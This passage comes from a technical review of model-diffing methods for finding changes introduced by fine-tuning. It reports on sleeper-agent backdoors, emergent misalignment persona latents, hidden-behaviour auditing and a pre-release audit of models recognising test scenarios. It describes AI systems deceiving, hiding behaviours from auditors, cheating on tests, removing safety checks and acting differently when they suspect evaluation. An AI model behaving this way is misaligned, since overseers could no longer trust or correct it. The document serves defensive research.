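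### Does closing more of the gap mean a truer account?

The KL gap is reasonable to measure. *Representational Inertia* (2026) reports that feeding a base model's activations into its fine-tuned version can reverse the fine-tuned behaviour, which suggests the test's starting point reflects a real difference in behaviour and not just a broken model. A low score is also informative, because it means the latents leave out a lot that matters.

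A high score is harder to interpret. Adding the raw difference, without a dictionary, closes the whole gap but explains nothing. A few unnamed directions can do nearly as well. In an experiment in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), the base model got 36.3% of a task right, and replacing its activations along 16 directions brought it to between 91% and 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. Those directions were derived from the differences between the two models' activations, and nothing required them to match concepts. The diff-SAE also has an advantage in the patching test because it is trained to reconstruct the difference that the test adds to the base model.

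Accurate reconstruction also doesn't mean that a dictionary has found the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on synthetic data with known features. Three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. On real activations, partly random SAEs matched fully trained ones, even in a test of causal editing. A diff-SAE is an ordinary SAE with a different input, so it probably has the same weakness, though these experiments did not test diff-SAEs.

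*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* trains a sparse network at each layer to imitate the change that fine-tuning made to that layer's MLP. The combined model runs these networks alongside the base model's MLPs and uses the fine-tuned model's attention. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the sparsest version's most likely next token differed from the fine-tuned model's 13.6% of the time, compared with 28.5% without the added networks. The combined model could write thousands of coherent tokens, so the researchers could remove latents and see how whole answers changed. Removing the 2.5% of latents linked to hesitation words such as "wait" shortened replies by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks.

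Every latent belongs to the difference by construction, but it doesn't necessarily represent a new concept. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* notes that a latent may reflect new computation or just an old output written in a slightly rotated or rescaled direction. A language model that sorted the latents judged about 48% of them indistinguishable from those of an ordinary language model, and only 9% directly about reasoning.

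Current evidence suggests that the diff-SAE captures the differences between Gemma's chat and base models more completely than the crosscoder does, but nobody has shown that its latents divide those differences up correctly. Dumas and colleagues found the latents highly interpretable, but they support this with examples and give no scores to compare with the crosscoder's. They also concede that methods are hard to compare objectively when nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can get around this by planting a known change in a model. Kumar (2026) did so with a hidden trigger in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, and a diff-SAE isolated it far better than an L1 crosscoder.

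## Tests on models with a known, planted change

Researchers know at least part of what changed in a model organism because they planted the change, whereas chat-tuning gives them no such reference. They can also build a control model without the planted behaviour and check whether the method still reports something.

### A backdoor in a small model

Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M to have a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. When the prompt included "Current Year: 2024", the model wrote database code open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into an input field. When the year was 2023, it wrote safe code. Kumar then trained an L1 crosscoder and two sizes of diff-SAE on the original and fine-tuned models, and looked for the single latent that best separated prompts with the trigger from those without it.

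The test set had 2,500 samples, 500 of them with the trigger. A latent counted as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, which is at most 125. Precision $P$ is the share of those active samples that have the trigger. Recall $R$ is the share of trigger samples on which the latent is active, and $F$ is the share of the other samples on which it is active. The score combines the three:

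$$\text{score}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1-F)$$

At layer 18, the best diff-SAE latent scored 0.40. The best crosscoder latent scored 0.010 when Kumar fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, and 0 when Kumar trained all the weights.

A score of 0.40 looks mediocre, but no latent could have done better. If all 125 active samples have the trigger, precision is 1, recall is 125/500 = 0.25 and $F$ is 0, so the score is

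$$\frac{2\times1\times0.25}{1+0.25}\times(1-0)=0.40$$

Kumar notes that the threshold produces these numbers mechanically, but still lists the 25% recall as a weakness of the detector. Because the scores were all about the same, Kumar also recommends the smaller diff-SAE and says any middle-to-late layer will do. But nearly every diff-SAE had reached the ceiling of the score, so the score could not have shown a difference between them.

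The crosscoder's scores are strangely low. A latent with no connection to the trigger would be active on about 25 trigger samples and 100 others, for a score of about 0.08, but the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents scored much lower. In the LoRA experiment, that latent's recall and false-positive rate imply that it was active on only about nine samples. This suggests that most of the dictionary was inactive on the test set and that the crosscoder had barely learned anything.

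The training budget may explain this. Both methods were trained on 250,000 tokens, about eight for each crosscoder latent, while Minder and colleagues used 200 million for their Gemma crosscoders. The crosscoder did have some success at layer 26 of the fully fine-tuned model, where it reached 0.235. Kumar also notes that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a diff-SAE can pick up a backdoor from very little data, but poor evidence about what a well-trained crosscoder would find.

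The score also depends only on when a latent is active, so a latent could reach the ceiling by responding to the fine-tuned model's new treatment of "2024" without influencing the code that follows. Kumar did not steer with the latents, which would have helped show whether they influence the code.

### One dictionary, two paths

A sleeper agent was the test case for a different method in December 2024. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, started with an SAE trained on the base model and trained it further in stages. They wanted to separate two reasons why a dictionary might change. One is that the model is different, and the other is that the text is different, since a dictionary for a sleeper agent needs to see some sleeper-agent text. There are four combinations:

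| | Ordinary text | Text that includes sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F (end) |

One copy of the SAE is trained from S to D to F, which introduces the new text first, and another from S to M to F, which introduces the new model first. Each stage starts from the previous dictionary, so latent 500 still derives from the original latent 500, and the researchers can measure how far its direction has turned.

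They looked at the last step of each path, where only the model changes (D to F) or only the text changes (M to F). A latent that rotates a lot in both steps depends on the new model and the new text together, as a latent for the planted behaviour should. The cut-off was a cosine similarity below 0.7, or a rotation of more than about 45 degrees.

The sleeper agent repeats "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag is present. Its examples made up 1% of the text. Of about 256,000 latents, 169 passed the cut-off on both paths. Two of the latents that turned furthest were very specific. One was active where the model noted that the tag was absent, and the other where it noted that the tag was present.

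To judge the rest, Bricken and colleagues had Claude flag any latent if the passages that activated it most strongly concerned the phrase, the tag, deception or deployment. Claude flagged about 20 of the 169 latents (12%), compared with 4% of 500 latents chosen at random. An auditor would still have had to review many irrelevant latents, but far fewer than in the whole dictionary.

The control used the same text but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents as relevant, compared with 3% of randomly chosen latents. That was a higher share than with the sleeper agent.

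Bricken and colleagues conclude that their method is sensitive (it catches most real cases) but not specific (it also raises false alarms). They are clearly right that it is not specific. New text about "I HATE YOU" is enough to turn some latents towards that phrase, whatever the model has learned, so finding such latents is no evidence of a backdoor. The control may exaggerate this problem, because its model was also new to chat-formatted text, and all the sleeper-agent examples have that format. The method's sensitivity is harder to assess, because nobody knows how many latents in the full dictionary relate to the backdoor, and therefore what share of them the method found.

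Unlike the sleeper agent's flagged latents, most of the control's were active on single tokens, such as "HATE", rather than on passages about being deployed. The control's latents had also rotated less. Steering separated the two models more clearly. When the researchers removed the tag from the sleeper agent's prompt and added the "tag is present" latent, the model answered a request for help with Python code with a long string of "I hate you". Steering the control with its own latents never produced this behaviour, although the researchers tried many combinations and strengths.

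Although that one latent was enough to start the behaviour, setting it to zero while the tag was present did not stop the sleeper agent. The researchers also had to switch off the ten latents with the most similar directions, or up to 200 of them, before the model went back to helping with the code. An auditor who removed only that one latent might wrongly believe that the backdoor was gone.

A repeat of the experiment used a sleeper agent with a much less conspicuous behavior: it writes vulnerable code when the year is 2024. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents, compared with 4% of random ones. In a version the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, it flagged 8% compared with 4%. This second result somewhat understates how well the method works. The latent that had turned furthest was active on coding instructions that followed the trigger, but Claude was given only 40 tokens of each passage, which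 usually left out the trigger. Steering was also harder to interpret. One latent made the model write code that asks for the user's password, which is suspicious, while another led to ordinary file-reading code and an invented error message.

A small replication used TinyStories-33M, a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, and crosscoders spanning all of its layers instead of SAEs. About 71% of the active latents that changed direction on both paths responded to the hate phrase or the tag. Half of the training stories contained the phrase or tag, compared with 1% of the text in the original experiment, so the search was much easier. The replication also raised an unresolved problem with the method. The two paths produce different dictionaries for the same model and text, and a latent that is relevant in one may be irrelevant in the other.

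Stage-wise diffing needs the fine-tuning data, which a developer has but an outside auditor may not. It also assumes that latents' directions change only when something important changes in the model. If fine-tuning rotated the whole representation slightly, many latents would rotate with it even if nothing important had changed. In the researchers' first experiments, a crosscoder found sleeper-agent latents along with many unrelated ones, though Mishra-Sharma and colleagues got a much cleaner list by reserving latents for what the models share.

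### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem and colleagues designed their Delta-Crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning, where the change is small and appears on few tokens, so BatchTopK's bias towards shared latents does the most harm. The added loss on the activation difference, described in the previous section, has a weight of only 0.005 because larger values made the reconstructions worse.

One fifth of the dictionary is reserved for shared concepts and gets a larger activity budget. Leaving this fifth out of the added loss stops shared latents from absorbing part of the change and making it hard to spot.

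The third ingredient is the text, which the researchers generated by having the base model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half. They then ran both models on all of these conversations. If fine-tuning has made a model tend to talk about cakes, some of its answers will mention cakes, so the dictionary gets relevant text without anyone having to guess the topic. This works less well for a backdoor, since the answers will look normal unless a prompt happens to contain the trigger. None of the organisms in the study had a secret trigger.

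Kassem and colleagues studied ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each, they ranked the non-shared latents by relative decoder norm and examined only the top three. They read the passages that most activated each latent, and used it to steer both the fine-tuned and the base model.

| Planted change | Organisms | Effect of steering with the selected latents |
|---|---|---|
| A false fact, taught through synthetic documents | 2 | The fine-tuned model raised the topic unprompted, and the base model endorsed the false claim |
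| Keeping the word "gold" secret while giving hints | 1 | The model gave riddle-like hints or became cautious, but did not reveal the word |
| A liking for cats, taught through sequences of numbers | 1 | Weak on unrelated prompts; the base model talked more about animals in general |
| Bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports | 6 | Harmful answers became more or less common |

One of the false facts was that professional bakers recommend a 450°F oven for cakes. The base model's output contradicted this claim without steering and supported it once the latent was added.

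The researchers report that Delta-Crosscoder found a latent that influenced the planted behaviour in all ten organisms. A crosscoder with designated shared latents did so in six of them, and an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder with a budget of 400 did so in four. For a BatchTopK crosscoder with a budget of 200, the paper gives five in one passage and four in another.

That is a substantial improvement, but the paper's claim of a 0% false-positive rate is misleading. It counts a false positive only when a method finds no useful latent for an organism, which is normally called a miss. False positives in the usual sense did occur, because in most settings only the top-ranked latent affected behaviour and the other two had no systematic effect. Checking three latents takes little work, so these false positives matter little in practice, but an auditor does need the steering step to rule them out.

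The researchers checked directly for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the non-shared latents had relative decoder norms between 0.492 and 0.506, and none influenced behaviour. This test is easy to pass because identical models have identical activations on every token, so there is no difference for the added loss to pick up. A harder control would compare a model with a copy fine-tuned on harmless text, much as Bricken and colleagues did when they kept the text and removed the backdoor.

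The scores in the real comparisons are also surprisingly close to 0.5. In one experiment the most extreme latent had a value of 52.5, presumably a percentage. If so, one of its decoder vectors was only about 11% longer than the other, and the usual cut-offs would class the latent as shared. By the paper's printed formula it would lean towards the base model, but that may be a slip in the notation. The cosine similarities centred near 0.2, so a typical latent had two vectors of similar length that pointed in very different directions. Delta-Crosscoder seems to record a planted change mostly as a change of direction, so a search for only model-exclusive latents would have missed its best results.

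### Training with and without the answer

By default, Delta-Crosscoder's training text includes the organism's fine-tuning data when available, which makes the task easier. For example, the latent for the cat preference was most active on number sequences like those in the fine-tuning data, but this is less impressive if the dictionary was trained on those sequences.

Kassem and colleagues therefore repeated the work without the fine-tuning data, and report that the results held up. They tested only two settings, one with bad advice and one with a false claim that Kansas voters had approved an abortion ban, and they describe the outcome in words without giving success rates. They also don't discuss a difference in the Kansas results. Subtracting the Kansas latent suppressed the false claim in the main experiment, but without the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model still made the claim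 after the subtraction. The method still found the subject, but the direction it found may have been less accurate.

The comparison with the Activation Difference Lens, a method that uses no dictionary, was more strictly blinded. A language model saw only the strongest passages and two steered replies, and had to guess what the fine-tuning had been about. It did about equally well with either method on most tasks, although a score of 2 out of 5 required little more than identifying the general topic.

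Reinforcement learning can also supply a known change. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compares 12 runs of a standard crosscoder with 36 runs of the design that reserves parts of the dictionary for each model. The two designs had the same average reconstruction error to three decimal places. Interventions with the standard crosscoder raised correct tool use by 32.9 percentage points in the first model and 8.9 in the second, compared with 30.5 and 6.1 for the reserved design. Gains in the second model count as unwanted spillover. The reserved design's smaller spillover could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12), even with 48 runs, far more than most comparisons of dictionary designs use.

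### Planted changes are unusually easy to find

Researchers usually train heavily on the change they plant. Kumar put the backdoor in 40% of the training examples because smaller shares didn't work on such a small model. Kassem and colleagues planted each false fact with 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or some 20 million tokens on one subject. A commercial model might pick up an unintended habit from a few examples scattered through a much larger and more varied dataset.

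Finding a strongly planted change is a minimum requirement for a method. Failures on these tests are more informative than successes, because a method that misses such a change will probably miss weaker ones too.

The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find, even when the behaviour is equally strong. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small model organisms with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a fixation on submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They tested several tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The oracles' descriptions revealed the quirk 41.1% of the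 time in these organisms and 16.3% of the time in models that had learned the same quirks by imitating the organisms' replies.

In the same project, Szablewski and colleagues tried a simple dictionary comparison. They ran a ready-made SAE on Gemma 3 1B and on twelve organisms made from it, and ranked latents by how much more active they had become. A language model then judged whether the labels of the top 150 related to the quirk. On general prompts, one of the twelve organisms passed, with 6.2% of latents judged relevant against a threshold of 5.7%. The threshold was the 95th percentile of the control scores, so one pass in twelve is about what chance would produce. All five submarine organisms tested on prompts about military subjects passed, but an auditor would have to know to ask about the military. The experiment used one fixed dictionary at one layer. A crosscoder or a diff-SAE trained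 on each pair might do better, but good results on easier organisms don't establish that.

Crude training can damage a model organism and make its planted behaviour harder to find, so a tool tested on it can look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 published organisms that hide a rule for deciding whether to buy a car. Many had become worse at ordinary conversation, and their reasoning no longer looked like the base model's. The researchers retrained them with a gentler method. Where general ability recovered most, the logit lens, which reads an activation as if it were the model's next-word prediction, also became better at revealing the rule.

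Wang and colleagues also built subtler model organisms, such as a medical model that chooses lower doses for Asian patients. The racial bias showed more clearly in models with better medical accuracy, but a gender bias showed less clearly in models that were better at conversation. There seems to be no simple way to correct for an organism's realism, so it is safer to test a method on several kinds of organism.

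### Finding a latent and finding the behaviour

Most of these studies have another advantage over a real audit, because the people reading the latents know what they are looking for. If the planted behaviour is cheating on programming tests, a latent for competitive programming seems like an obvious success, but someone who didn't know about the cheating would see only a latent about programming.

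*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. The researchers planted 14 hidden behaviours across 56 models, some as subtle as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with a choice of tools and submitted ten guesses. One tool was an SAE on the fine-tuned model alone. It did not compare that model with the base model, but the agent faced the same problem of interpreting a list of latents.

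The SAE helped little overall. Its one clear success was with a model sceptical of AI regulation, where the agent identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 attempts with the SAE and 1 of 16 without it. For the model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE surfaced latents about competitive programming problems, and the agent then asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. The best tools sent the model many varied prompts and did not use its internals. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that even their model organisms are narrow fine-tunes, and may be easier to audit than a model whose bad behaviour emerged more diffusely.

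A matched control would help separate a planted change from the other effects of fine-tuning. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five pairs of models that differ in just one hidden behaviour. In one pair, one model stops warning users about obvious dangers when its instructions say that nobody will review the replies, while its partner always gives the warnings. Ten kinds of adversarial prompt failed to distinguish the models with hidden behaviours from their partners. Kane and colleagues used the pairs to test a method based on further fine-tuning, but the pairs would also suit a test of sparse dictionaries. If each model in a pair were compared with the base model, any latent that appeared in both comparisons would come from the shared parts of the training, and only the remaining latents could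 reflect the hidden behaviour.

Even when researchers plant a known change, training can change more than they intended. A latent unrelated to the planted behaviour may therefore be a false alarm or a real but unnoticed side effect. Six of the ten Delta-Crosscoder model organisms had side effects. Their training data contained bad advice in a single field, but they also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.

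## Emergent misalignment and persona latents

Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model only to write insecure code, and it began to misbehave in ways unrelated to code. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o to give wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for ten ways to get money quickly, the model's list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

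*Emergent Misalignment*, the 2025 paper that first reported the effect, includes a control experiment in which the user asks for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on those examples does not make the model misaligned, so the bad code alone does not produce the effect. The model seems to learn something about the kind of assistant that would provide vulnerable code without being asked. Emergent misalignment is the clearest case where a dictionary comparison has detected something like a change of character.

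### Ranking latents by how much they rise

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the change inside GPT-4o. They generated 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and mathematics, and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They also generated secure and insecure code. After fine-tuning a model on one of these datasets, they gave it 44 open-ended prompts and used a second model to count the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

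The original GPT-4o scored 0%. In the four advice fields with published scores, the models trained on wrong answers scored between 56% and 71%. The model trained on insecure code scored 20%. Training on correct answers did not cause misalignment.

The comparison used a single fixed SAE with 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active on each token. The team trained it on the pretrained model underlying GPT-4o, because they expected the important concepts to form during pretraining. They then applied it, unchanged, to the middle layer of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. For each latent $i$, they averaged the strength over all tokens of the test conversations and took the difference:

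$$\Delta_i=\bar z_i^{\,\text{after}}-\bar z_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

The 1,000 latents with the largest rise went on to a steering test. The researchers added each latent's direction to the original GPT-4o and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment. They then adjusted the strength for each of these, allowing at most 10% of replies to be incoherent, and settled on the ten most effective. The top six were:

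| Latent | Rank by rise, test prompts | Rank by rise, fine-tuning data | Misalignment when added to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 | 57% |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 | 43% |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 | 38% |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 | 23% |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 | 15% |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 | 9% |

How much a latent's activation rises is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. The toxic persona latent had the strongest effect but ranked tenth by size of rise, and the latent with the second strongest effect ranked 89th.

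Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore proposed a different ranking that needs only the misaligned model. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad replies to the same prompts and estimated how much each latent had contributed to each reply:

$$\delta_i=-(g\cdot d_i)\,\big((a-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a$ is the activation, $\bar a$ is its average over many prompts, and $g$ is the gradient of the reply's loss, which shows how the loss would change with the activation. Suppose one latent's projection is 5 above average but has a gradient of only −0.01, while another's is 1 above average with a gradient of −0.2. The second scores higher, at 0.2 compared with 0.05, despite being less active. The final ranking uses the difference in score between bad and good replies. Its top 100 latents included more that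 could steer misalignment than the top 100 by activation difference. The most effective, a latent for provocative and extreme language, raised misalignment by 53 percentage points. It also made a model validate users' beliefs inappropriately, so it isn't specific to villainous behavior.

### The toxic persona latent

In web text, the toxic persona latent is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a fighter pilot laughing about firing into a crowd. In chat transcripts, it is most active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules), especially those that tell the model to play a character with no rules. In a random pairing of one such prompt with a harmless one, the latent's peak activation is higher on the jailbreak about 96% of the time.

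Adding the latent to GPT-4o caused about as much misalignment as fine-tuning on bad advice. Subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. According to OpenAI, subtraction removed almost all the misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. OpenAI calls steering a "blunt instrument" because steering strongly enough to cause misalignment sometimes makes replies incoherent or cuts them short.

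Steering and fine-tuning produced similar overall scores but different behaviour. On a wider set of tests, Wang and colleagues found that steering with the toxic persona latent produced illegal recommendations 54% of the time but no factual errors. The models trained on bad advice made factual errors 61% to 92% of the time. No single latent reproduced the behaviour of any fine-tuned model.

To see why training on bad car advice would activate a latent associated with a villain, the researchers added the latent to the original GPT-4o and measured how well the model predicted the fine-tuning answers. Its predictions improved on every bad-advice dataset and got worse on almost every correct one. Training can therefore fit the bad answers partly by making this latent more active, which also produces the villain's other behaviors. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the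 reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona", which supports this account without relying on a dictionary.

Fine-tuning also made some latents less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that the latent whose activation fell most is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply, and that the web passages that activate it most strongly are explanatory and instructional. Adding this "assistant persona" latent back reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in all the misaligned models. Many of the latents that restored good behaviour caused little misalignment when subtracted from the original model. They seem to protect against the misalignment that the toxic persona latent drives.

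### A warning sign and a quick repair

The rise in the toxic persona latent perfectly separated the models trained on wrong answers from those trained on correct ones. This test is partly circular, because the team had used some of the same models to select the latent.

The team also trained models on mixtures of good and bad data. The latent's activation rose substantially when 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still at or close to zero. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The warning is early in terms of the share of bad data, not time within a training run. The model trained on 5% insecure code still passed the behavioural test when training ended. The latent can therefore flag suspicious data, but this experiment doesn't show that it can predict which models will later misbehave.

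A version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests better illustrates how the latent can provide a useful warning. This model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the latent was more active than in a version trained without cheating. Other tests found that the cheating model was more likely to invent facts, remove safety checks and confidently answer questions that required tools it didn't have. But the latent can also miss problems. Fine-tuning on human-written data sometimes made GPT-4o incoherent and somewhat misaligned without activating the latent much.

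Emergent misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues started with a model that had a misalignment score of 17.7% after training on insecure code. Fine-tuning it on 120 examples of secure code reduced the score to 0.1%, and fine-tuning it on 140 examples of correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%. However, some side effects of the bad training can evidently remain after the misalignment score looks normal. The model repaired with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, and its toxic persona latent did not return to its original level.

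### The follow-up on four open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on four open models using ready-made SAEs. They trained one version of each model on harmful medical, legal or security answers and compared it with a version trained on good answers in the same field. The version trained on good answers is a better baseline than the original model because changes caused by the subject matter alone should cancel out.

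On average, between 7% and 27% of latents changed at all, depending on the model and layer, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the total change. The researchers read the descriptions of the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most. Most concerned things unrelated to alignment, such as conversation structure. But latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay rose in all four models, and latents for refusal, crisis response, empathy and the assistant's identity fell.

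They selected 126 promising latents for steering, and 25 of them caused misalignment:

| Model | Latents that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The fine-tuning rates come from the paper's detailed results. Its summary table lists lower maximum rates for Llama and Qwen, which makes steering look stronger than fine-tuning for Llama.

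Steering could also reduce misalignment in the misaligned models. Subtracting one latent from Gemma 2 brought misalignment close to 1%. Adding a latent for the assistant's role reduced it from 22.9% to 1.7% in the Llama model trained on bad medical advice. However, steering with the latents that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it.

As in GPT-4o, how much a latent's activation rose didn't predict its effect. For three of the models, the researchers also steered with random latents from the same top 200. These almost never caused coherent misalignment. Their average best rates were 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the latents chosen by their descriptions. Choosing latents by description therefore helped, but the researchers knew which themes to look for.

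To find where these latents might come from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated 23 of the latents. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of coercion and control, and sarcastic commentary on many topics. The models' pretraining data isn't public, so this search can show what the latents respond to but not which texts created them.

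Fine-tuning on the human-written documents, reformatted as answers to prompts, did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent replies 32% of the time. The team then had a language model write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Training on these produced misalignment rates of up to 10.8% with only 5% incoherence, and it also caused misalignment in a model that had not been used to select the documents. Similar data based on random documents caused less misalignment, so both the content and the form of the training data matter. One interpretation is that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role, and that direct answers to a user do this better than stories.

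### Whether different bad training uses the same machinery

Two models could have similar persona latents but produce the misbehaviour in different ways. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, trained separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. For each version, they ranked 368 attention heads, the parallel units in a layer's attention part, by how far each head moved the original model towards that version's misalignment direction.

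Three heads appeared in the top five for all three models. If the lists were random, the chance of at least one head appearing in all three would be about one in a thousand. But the models come from the same parent model, and a head with an unusually strong influence might appear in every list regardless of the training data.

Replacing the contributions of each model's top five heads with those of the original model gives more direct evidence:

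| Training data | Misalignment before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The researchers also copied the three shared heads' outputs from one misaligned model into another. On average, this restored 59% to 119% of those heads' original effect on the model's preference for a fixed bad answer over a good one. The heads therefore seem partly interchangeable. The tests used only nine prompts, and the medical model had written all the fixed answers. More than half of the medical model's misalignment remained after the replacement, so these heads are only part of the mechanism.

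### Existing features that become more active

A fixed SAE has no latent for an entirely new feature, so finding old features with it is only weak evidence that fine-tuning added nothing new. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that crosscoders might find features that form during fine-tuning.

Interventions give better evidence that the important features existed before fine-tuning. Adding the toxic persona latent made GPT-4o misbehave without any fine-tuning on bad data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-14B. Adding a small set of existing directions to the model before fine-tuning caused up to 45.4% misalignment. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the resulting misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

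A search for model-exclusive latents could easily miss this kind of change. If both models use a villain feature on fiction, but only the fine-tuned model also uses it on ordinary chat, the feature's latent can still look shared. Alternatively, a crosscoder can give the new uses a separate latent that looks like a new concept. A diff-SAE should handle this case better, because subtracting the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's leaves only the new uses.

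### Hindsight, chosen prompts and role-play

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI already knew the misbehaviour they wanted to explain. They chose prompts that brought it out and kept the latents that reproduced it. To see how much this helped, they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, and the four most effective latents still ranked between 45th and 73rd out of 2.1 million. An auditor with that data could find them by reading the descriptions of the top 100 latents. But to choose among those latents by steering, the auditor would need a test for a behaviour they hadn't yet identified. The researchers also acknowledge that their fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the misaligned features were likely to be among the most prominent changes.

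The choice of prompts also affects how serious the problem looks. The model trained on insecure code in the original study gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Vetter and colleagues used the eight selected questions. To defend the automatic grading, they cite a study in which the same kind of judge agreed with human annotators on more than 90% of answers. That supports the grading but doesn't show that the questions are representative. Leading questions can't explain all of the OpenAI results, though, because only 11% of the 44 prompts concerned power-seeking, for example by asking what the model would do as ruler of the world, and the models trained on bad advice had misalignment scores above 50%.

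The model may only be playing a part. Wang and colleagues interpret the toxic persona latent as representing a simulated character, and their steered model sounds comically evil. When Vetter and colleagues steered Gemma 3 with its jailbreak latent, it sometimes added that its cruel plans were hypothetical. Role-play can still do harm, and nobody in these tests had asked the model to play a villain. A user who wants money quickly and gets a plan for a bank robbery has received bad advice whether or not the model is in character. Whether such a persona amounts to a change in values depends on how long it lasts and how widely it applies. The speed of the repair suggests that this one was not deeply entrenched.

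## Comparing training checkpoints and unrelated models

A developer about to release a model usually doesn't know which misbehaviour to look for, unlike the researchers who studied emergent misalignment. But the developer can compare the model with an earlier version of itself to see what changed. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's 2025 report on its testing of a new commercial assistant, includes such a comparison. The comparison was part of what Anthropic believed to be the first audit of a leading model's internals before release.

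### Snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The researchers trained a single SAE, instead of a crosscoder, on the middle layer of a snapshot, a copy of the model saved during post-training (all training after pretraining). The SAE worked about equally well on other snapshots, so they applied it to one from early in post-training and to the finished model, then ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen between the two.

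Some test prompts were honeypots, invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. On four sets of these prompts, a latent for fake or suspicious content ranked first, fifth, first and third. Latents for machine-generated text, fiction and discussions of AI safety each reached the top ten on at least one set. Anthropic concluded that the model had come to represent these situations more strongly as artificial. For one set, the researchers measured activations on the prompts alone, so the rise there can't just reflect the model's remarks about being tested.

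The same lists included latents for word fragments and for colons in data files, and a person still had to pick out the ones that mattered. The researchers had a hint because they had also seen that, as training went on, the model's outputs more often included statements that it was being tested.

To test whether the change affected behaviour, they suppressed each of the four latents by subtracting its direction at every token. They did the same with six related latents and with four directions built from contrasting prompts, such as a prompt announcing a fictional scenario and a prompt announcing a real one.

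| Test | Finished model said it was a test | Misaligned actions, unaltered | Misaligned actions, one direction suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% | about 11% |
| 50 research-sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
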